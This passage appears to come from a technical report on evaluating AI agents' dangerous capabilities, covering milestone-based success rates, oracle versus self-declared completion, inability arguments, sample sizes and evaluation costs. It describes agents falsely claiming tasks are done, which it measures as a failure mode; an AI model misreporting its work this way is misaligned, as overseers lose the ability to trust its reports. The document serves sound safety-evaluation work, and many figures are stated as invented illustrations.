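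These experiments used short tasks and models that are now old, and the prompt told the agents when to submit. They also counted both wrong and missing answers as failures, so they can't show how often an agent reached a milestone without recognizing it.

### Which rate an inability argument needs

An inability argument needs an upper limit on success, and the verified product is too low to serve as one whenever someone else can judge whether a stage is finished. Recognizing a result is often much easier than producing it. A person who cannot configure a network service can still open a browser on another computer and see whether the page loads, and a short script could do the same and tell the agent to continue. In the five-stage example, such help would triple the success rate without any change to the model.

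Even the attained rate from a self-declared trial can be too low, because an operator who answers "not yet" to a false claim gives the agent more time, as the oracle arm does. Chaining the earlier invented results for the two arms shows how much this could matter:

| Rate used for each stage | One stage | Two stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified completion, self-declared arm | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
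| Attained, self-declared arm | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Attained, oracle arm | 65% | 42% | 11.6% |

An evaluator who reported the top row would understate the five-stage success of an agent with a helpful operator by a factor of 22.

A defender of the lower figure could answer that this kind of help isn't always available. An expert may need longer to check whether a statistical analysis has found a real effect than the agent needed to run it. The evaluator knows the answer only because it built the task. In such cases, the oracle arm gives the imagined attacker information that only the evaluator has, and it credits the agent with a success that nobody outside the test could have distinguished from its failures.

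This is a good reason to decide stage by stage, but the evaluator should have to show that a realistic operator couldn't judge the result, even with scripts and a second model. If four of the five stages in the 50-trial example are easy to check and the fifth is not, multiplying the attained rates for those four by the verified rate for the fifth gives 6.2 percent. When the evidence doesn't settle whether an operator could judge a result, an inability argument should use the higher rate, since its purpose is to rule out success.

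If the concern is instead that a model could carry out a long task without human help, the model must recognize for itself when each stage is finished. Because it may lack this ability, oracle rates could overstate what it can do alone. A developer who relied on them could restrict a model for something it can do only when an evaluator supervises every stage.

But an agent without a human operator may still be able to write its own tests or ask a second model, and developers can train it to notice errors. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful recoveries, it recognized 35.2 percent of its inherited errors, up from 19.9 percent. The verified product also leaves out recovery, so it isn't an upper limit even for an agent that works alone.

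Full runs without outside signals give the most direct evidence about an agent that must declare its own milestones complete. If success is too rare to measure that way, the evaluator can chain results from individual stages, including trials that start with the agent wrongly believing it has completed the previous milestone. Without data on recovery, a cautious evaluator could assume that the agent always recovers from such a mistake and finishes the task. In the two-stage example, this assumption raises the estimated success rate from 26 to 43 percent.

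None of these products rules out success by a route that skips the milestones, so the milestone method is safest for tasks that leave little choice of route. For example, to create a Bitcoin wallet, the agent must download the software before creating the wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

### What ten failures at every stage can support

An inability argument often relies on a record with no successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, published in October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying. Their example is the four-milestone task "Implement paper" from the 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone.

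The calculation asks how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. An attempt means one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what a failure costs:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports only 10.

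To see where these numbers come from, suppose the agent has the same success rate p at every milestone. The chance of forty failures in forty trials is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5 percent when p reaches 8.8 percent, so the record can't rule out any rate up to 8.8 percent. Letting the rates differ between milestones doesn't allow the product of the success rates to be larger.

If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which at that rate have a probability of about 0.00006. Among B attempts, there are B − 3 places where a run of four could end. The risk is therefore at most:

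(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1 percent up to B = 169. The computer-assisted proof reaches 185 by calculating the risk more exactly.

If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall anywhere among the attempts. The chance of at least four successes is below 1 percent with 10 attempts and above 1 percent with 11.

More trials widen the gap between the two cases:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts supported if failure erases progress | Attempts supported if progress is kept |
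|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Most software tasks are closer to the right-hand column. A program the agent has installed is still there after a failed attempt to configure it, and an operator can save a copy of the machine after each completed stage. But saving the right copy requires knowing that the stage is complete. An agent that can't recognize success might save a broken machine or overwrite a working one. A supplied stop signal can therefore increase the risk in two ways, by making each stage more likely to succeed and by letting the operator save the completed work.

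### An assumption that the trials don't test

The calculation applies to real use only if success rates are no higher in deployment than in the prepared trials. This must hold after every possible history, whatever the agent has tried, remembered or learned from a user. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the trials do not test it.

The average success rate at each milestone isn't enough to estimate the chance of completing the whole task, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a hidden factor, such as a particular wording of the instructions, makes every attempt succeed in one campaign out of ten and fail in the other nine. Trials from fresh start states would show a 10 percent success rate at each of two milestones, and multiplying those rates gives a 1 percent chance of completing both in two attempts. The true chance is 10 percent, because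 the same factor decides both attempts.

The assumption can also fail because the agent starts from a better position in real use. An agent that installed the web service itself may remember where the configuration file is, while one that starts from a prepared machine has to look for it. States in which the agent wrongly believes it has completed a milestone will often have the opposite effect, since unfinished work usually makes the next stage harder. An average over both kinds of state could look reassuring even if the agent does much better from some of its own states than the prepared trials suggest.

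Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their figures as a conditional calculation, and say that it is not a statement about the Gemini models. The calculation assumes a fixed route to the goal, as the milestone method does.

### No verified completions is weaker than no attainments

The same arithmetic can mislead if evaluators score a trial as zero when the agent reached the milestone but did not recognize it. Suppose an agent reaches each of four milestones in 30 percent of trials but recognizes only a tenth of its successes. Its verified completion rate is 3 percent, so forty trials have a 30 percent chance of producing no verified completions. An evaluator who used those forty zeros in the calculation would conclude that the risk over 10 attempts is at most 1 percent, even if the agent keeps its progress.

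That conclusion would be correct for an agent that gets credit only when it recognizes its own success, provided the other assumptions hold. But if an operator recognized and preserved each success, the agent would have a 35 percent chance of completing all four stages in 10 attempts. Checking the hidden log would have exposed the problem, because the agent would have reached the milestone in about twelve of the forty trials on average.

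Zero verified completions therefore do not by themselves place a useful limit on the attained rate. Evaluators who want to rule out success with an operator's help need to report the number of attainments, preferably from an oracle arm.

No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to let readers make this distinction, although developers and government institutes may have run unpublished tests that would. Some general evaluation tools check claims about whole tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) defines a "False Success Claim" as a run in which the agent saw positive evidence for its work and declared the task done, but the verifier gave it no credit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) regrades the run before comparing the result with the agent's final claim, so that an error in the original grading doesn't make a true claim look false.

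A proposed benchmark for defensive security work comes closer to scoring each stage. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) deducts a point for every wrong claim about the state of a system, such as marking a file path as encrypted when it isn't. The deduction can't exceed 20 percent of the marks available for that outcome at that checkpoint. The grader subtracts these penalties from the marks for correct work, so an agent that found little and claimed little could score the same as one that found a lot and made many false claims.

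## How many trials are needed and what they cost

Requiring the agent to declare each milestone complete makes stage trials more expensive in four ways. The evaluator needs more trials for the same precision, some trials last longer, someone has to build and validate the hidden completion test, and someone has to review the claims that conflict with its results. People's time is the largest expense if a trial costs a couple of dollars, but the number of trials matters most if each one costs hundreds.

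### Trials needed for the same precision

The relative variance of an estimate is its variance divided by the square of the true value. For a product of stage success rates, it is approximately:

Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the success rate at stage i and nᵢ is the number of trials at that stage. This is the formula Højmark and colleagues derived, rearranged so that each stage can have its own number of trials. A lower success rate raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so an evaluator who multiplies verified completion rates gets a less precise estimate from the same trials.

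In the 50-trial example, the agent attained the milestone 60 percent of the time and correctly declared it 48 percent of the time. Over five such stages, the two products compare as follows:

| | Attained | Verified completion |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at each stage | 60% | 48% |
| (1 − p)/(np) with 50 trials | 0.0133 | 0.0217 |
| Relative standard error over five stages | 26% | 33% |
| Product, with approximate 95% interval | 7.8% (4.7 to 12.9%) | 2.5% (1.3 to 4.9%) |
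| Trials per stage for a 26% relative error | 50 | 82 |

The verified product needs about 63 percent more trials to be as precise, relative to its size, as the attained product.

The formula underestimates the relative variance when there are few trials. With ten trials and a true rate of 48 percent at each of five stages, it gives 0.54, while the exact value is 0.67.

Running the same number of trials at every stage is rarely the best use of them. For a fixed total, the relative variance is smallest when each stage's share of the trials is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is that stage's success rate. If one stage has a 90 percent success rate and another 10 percent, splitting 100 trials equally gives a relative variance of 0.18, but running 10 at the easier stage and 90 at the harder one reduces it to 0.11. The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance and needs a short pilot to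 estimate them roughly.

The evaluator can't use a pilot with no successes to decide how to divide the trials among the stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* covers the case where every trial fails and the evaluator wants to show that the risk is small. As success becomes very rare, the best division approaches an equal split among the stages that still hold the agent back. Stages that the agent would almost certainly complete within its allowed attempts should get almost no trials.

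Repeated trials are necessary even with the randomness in a model's output turned off. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. Single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass chosen. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, the scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Runs diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

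Some tasks need far more runs than others. Wiedmann and colleagues put the scores from their scientific tasks on a common scale and calculated 95 percent intervals from five runs. The interval for estimating redshifts was 4.4 times as wide as the one for astronomy questions. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the redshift task would need roughly 20 times as many runs for an equally narrow interval.

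### When the agent rarely succeeds

The recognition rate depends only on the trials in which the agent attained the milestone. In the 50-trial example there were 30, and the agent recognized 24 of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 61 to 92 percent. At a stage where the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, 50 trials produce only five successes on average, and getting 30 would take about 300 trials.

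If the agent attains a milestone in five trials and recognizes it in all five, its recognition rate is 100 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval extends down to 48 percent. The usual standard error formula gives zero here, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that such a zero doesn't establish that the true rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent. If the agent never attains the milestone, there is no recognition rate to estimate, and the report should state this rather than give a rate of zero.

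The evaluator can fill this gap by preparing states in which the milestone is already complete, rather than waiting for the agent to succeed. If the agent correctly identifies all 40 of 40 different working machines, the lower end of the interval rises to 91 percent. At the stage the agent completes 10 percent of the time, it would take about 400 full trials to collect 40 successes.

As with any recognition probe, though, the 91 percent comes from an agent that was asked for a judgement and had no memory of doing the work. The evaluator can avoid asking by starting an ordinary self-declared trial on a machine that already works. If the agent inspects the machine and declares the milestone met, it has recognized success without being asked. However, the instruction to get the service working implies that it is broken, so this version may understate how well the agent recognizes success. Neither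 version shows whether the agent can reach the milestone.

### What longer trials cost

Suppose each of the 50 trials has a budget of 200 steps, and agents that reach the milestone do so at step 60 on average. With oracle termination, the trial ends there. If the agent must declare completion instead, it takes two more steps before a correct declaration and makes false declarations at step 80. Agents that never declare anything use the whole budget. These step counts are invented.

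| Outcome | Trials | Oracle termination | Self-declared, ends at the claim | Self-declared, continues after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | 24 | 1,440 | 1,488 | 1,488 |
| Missed success | 6 | 360 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| False claim | 10 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Plain failure | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total steps | 50 | 5,800 | 5,488 | 6,688 |

When false claims end the trial, the self-declared arm uses 5 percent fewer steps than the oracle arm because it stops ten agents that might have noticed their mistake or reached the milestone later. Keeping them running takes 1,200 steps. The oracle column in this example is based on the assumption that none of the ten would have succeeded, and any success would lower its step count.

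Precision has a larger effect on the total number of steps. Running 82 trials instead of 50 raises the total for trials with self-declared milestones to about 9,000 steps if false claims end the trial and 11,000 if they don't.

Steps are also an imperfect measure of cost, because late steps are more expensive than early ones when the scaffold sends the model the whole history at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads 11 times as much in a 200-step trial as in a 60-step trial, though the trial has only 3.3 times as many steps. The model reads 12 percent less text in the self-declared arm than in the oracle arm if trials end at the claim, and 25 percent more if they continue. Scaffolds that summarize old text, and providers that charge less for text the model has already processed, reduce the extra cost of late steps.

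A shorter time limit saves money but can cut off runs that would have succeeded. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) scores agents at checkpoints during three-hour runs. Agents solved the task in 189 of 1,143 runs, and 42 percent of those solutions came after the one-hour checkpoint. A one-hour limit would barely have affected GPT-6 Astra, which solved 34 of its 36 tasks within that time, but it would have lowered the scores of slow models such as Hy4. Hy4 needs fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task (a median of 58 against 68) but completes fewer than 80 steps in three hours. A limit on steps and a limit on time can therefore rank the same models differently.

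An evaluator who logs costs throughout each run doesn't have to pick the right spending limit in advance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs security agents up to one spending limit and then calculates the success rate at every smaller limit. This works because the agents aren't told their cost or token budgets. If they were, they might act differently under a smaller budget, and the evaluator could not reconstruct the shorter runs from the longer ones. Self-declared trials with a visible budget have the same problem, because an agent may hurry its declaration as the budget runs out.

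Some methods cut costs by predicting how a run will end. *EarlyEval* (2026) halts a run once its predictor is confident enough of the outcome, and reports large savings in steps on three benchmarks with little change to agents' success rates or ranking. This works for evaluations that need only the final result, but in a self-declared trial, halting a run that seems bound to fail would keep evaluators from seeing whether the agent makes a false claim or admits failure.

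### What evaluators pay

The cost of one trial varies widely. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Their models and prices date from 2025. One complete evaluation cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

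The scaffold can affect cost as much as the model does. On the same web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

Long tasks cost much more. According to UK AISI's *HiBayES*, solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The models started from an already optimized version, much as in a stage trial, and METR allowed up to $10,000 in compute.

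Evaluators can cap the cost of each trial. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) limits every run to 80 steps and $1.50. With that cap, 82 trials at each of five stages would cost at most $615. At an assumed $200 per trial, the same trials would cost $82,000.

Published figures for human work are harder to find. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week before they built a shared harness, which cut the time to hours. Neither figure includes writing a hidden test and trying it on machines that are one step short of the milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* explicitly excludes the cost of constructing or reaching the milestone states.

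Kapoor and colleagues also show why the evaluator should validate the harness before starting expensive runs. They had to exclude evaluations they had already paid for after discovering that one scaffold's built-in examples contained test tasks.

Human review can cost more than the runs. UK AISI reports that a security test of its own computing environment used less than £1,000 in tokens in total. Source-code analysis was easy to set up but took more human time than any other approach in the test, because experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. Reviewing disputed completion claims is a different job, but it also needs someone who understands the system well enough to overrule an automatic result.

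Language models can do some of the reading. Kapoor and colleagues used them to search 1,634 transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. Reviewers can use such a sample to estimate how many flags are wrong, but they also need to read unflagged transcripts to find behaviour the model missed.

The next table estimates the cost of one stage in the 50-trial example at two prices per trial. It prices human work at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its speed-up test. The working hours are invented. They allow eight hours to build and validate the completion test, and 20 minutes each to review every false claim, every missed success and five of the verified completions.

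| | At $1.84 per trial | At $200 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trials that end at the claim | $92 | $10,000 |
| 32 more trials for equal precision | $59 | $6,400 |
| Continuing the first 50 after false claims | $20 | $2,200 |
| Building and validating the test | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Reviewing 21 trials | $1,050 | $1,050 |

Running fewer trials saves almost nothing in the first column. In the second column, a week spent making the completion test more reliable costs less than 32 extra trials. The evaluator pays for the test once and can reuse it for later models as long as it stays hidden.

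### Repeated trials or new start states

Fifty trials from one prepared machine can show precisely how an agent does on that machine, but they say little about others. A method from Milletarì and Kundu separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They consider M tasks with N runs each and give the variance of the average success rate as:

τ²/M + q/(M × N)

The first term comes from real differences between tasks, where τ² is the variance of their true success rates. The second comes from chance in individual runs, where q is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

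The worked example has 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average result is 48 percent, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is almost three times too small.

In a stage trial, the start states take the place of tasks. Suppose the agent's success rate averages 60 percent but varies between start states with a standard deviation of 20 points:

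| Design | Trials | Standard error for these start states only | Standard error for all similar start states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 20 trials each | 100 | 4.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 5 states, 40 trials each | 200 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 states, 20 trials each | 200 | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 states, 1 trial each | 100 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |

Doubling the trials on the same five machines hardly improves an estimate for machines in general. It helps a great deal if only those five matter, for example because a company will always start the agent from one of five standard installations. The formula also assumes that the start states are a random sample, so if all the machines are unusually tidy, running more trials on them can't correct the bias.

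Repeated trials are worthwhile, too, when new start states are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per state is:

N = √((q/τ²) × (cost of a new state ÷ cost of a trial))

With the numbers above, q/τ² is 5. If preparing a state costs as much as 20 trials, the evaluator should run about 10 trials from each state. If the success rates varied by only 5 points between states, the best number of trials per state would be about 44. Copies of states saved from the agent's own runs cost almost nothing, so an evaluator using them should test many states with few trials of each. The copies must come from different runs, because copies from the same run share its history.

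HiBayES fits one statistical model to all levels of the data, so that results from one group inform the estimates for another. UK AISI developed it for small samples and applied it to an agent benchmark in which models solved some tasks every time and others never. Such a model could estimate the recognition rate at this stage by combining the five successes out of five with evidence from other stages. If the other stages counted as much as 20 trials with 80 percent recognition, the estimate for this stage would be 84 percent instead of 100.

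For a stage with no attained trials, the same calculation would return 80 percent, based entirely on data from the other stages. That is a reasonable guess only if recognizing success is about equally hard at every stage. If it isn't, the model will pull the estimates for easy and hard stages towards the average, so the report should give the raw counts alongside the modelled rates.

### An order of spending for a small budget

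The evaluator should start with the hidden log of completion-test results, which needs no extra calls to the model. Running the one-minute test for the web service for all 6,688 steps would take about 111 hours of machine time, but the evaluator can test many saved copies in parallel. Testing only a few copies to narrow down the moment of success would take less machine time, but could miss a repair that the agent later undid.

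Recognition probes come next, at the stages where the log contains few trials in which the agent reached the milestone. Forty probes of ten steps each would use 400 steps, about 7 percent of the number used by the self-declared arm. The probes are most useful where the agent almost never succeeds by itself, because where it often succeeds, the log already shows how often it notices.

The evaluator should run an oracle arm only after that, and only at stages where it could change the conclusion. The evaluator can identify these stages from the log, because only agents that claimed completion early can gain from the arm. In the 50-trial example, no agent gave up early, so the rate could rise from 60 to at most 80 percent, apart from chance variation.

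Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent completes a five-stage task less than 10 percent of the time even with an operator's help, and the trials give these invented results:

| Stage | Attained | False claims | Highest possible attained rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 2% | 62% |
| 4 | 70% | 2% | 72% |
| 5 | 60% | 2% | 62% |

The product of the measured rates is 7.6 percent, and the product of the highest possible rates is 11.5 percent. With the measured rate for stage 2 and the highest possible rates for the other four stages, the product is 8.6 percent. Whether the result stays below the limit therefore depends on stage 2, and an oracle arm at the other stages would be wasted.

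An evaluator needs about 170 trials in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant rise in the attained rate if the true rise is from 50 to 65 percent. With 100 in each arm, the chance is only 58 percent. Measuring missed successes takes far fewer trials, because the log shows both what the agent did and what it declared in the same trial. An evaluator who can't run enough trials in each arm at stage 2 should report the range from the log, 60 to 80 percent, with the sampling error at each end.
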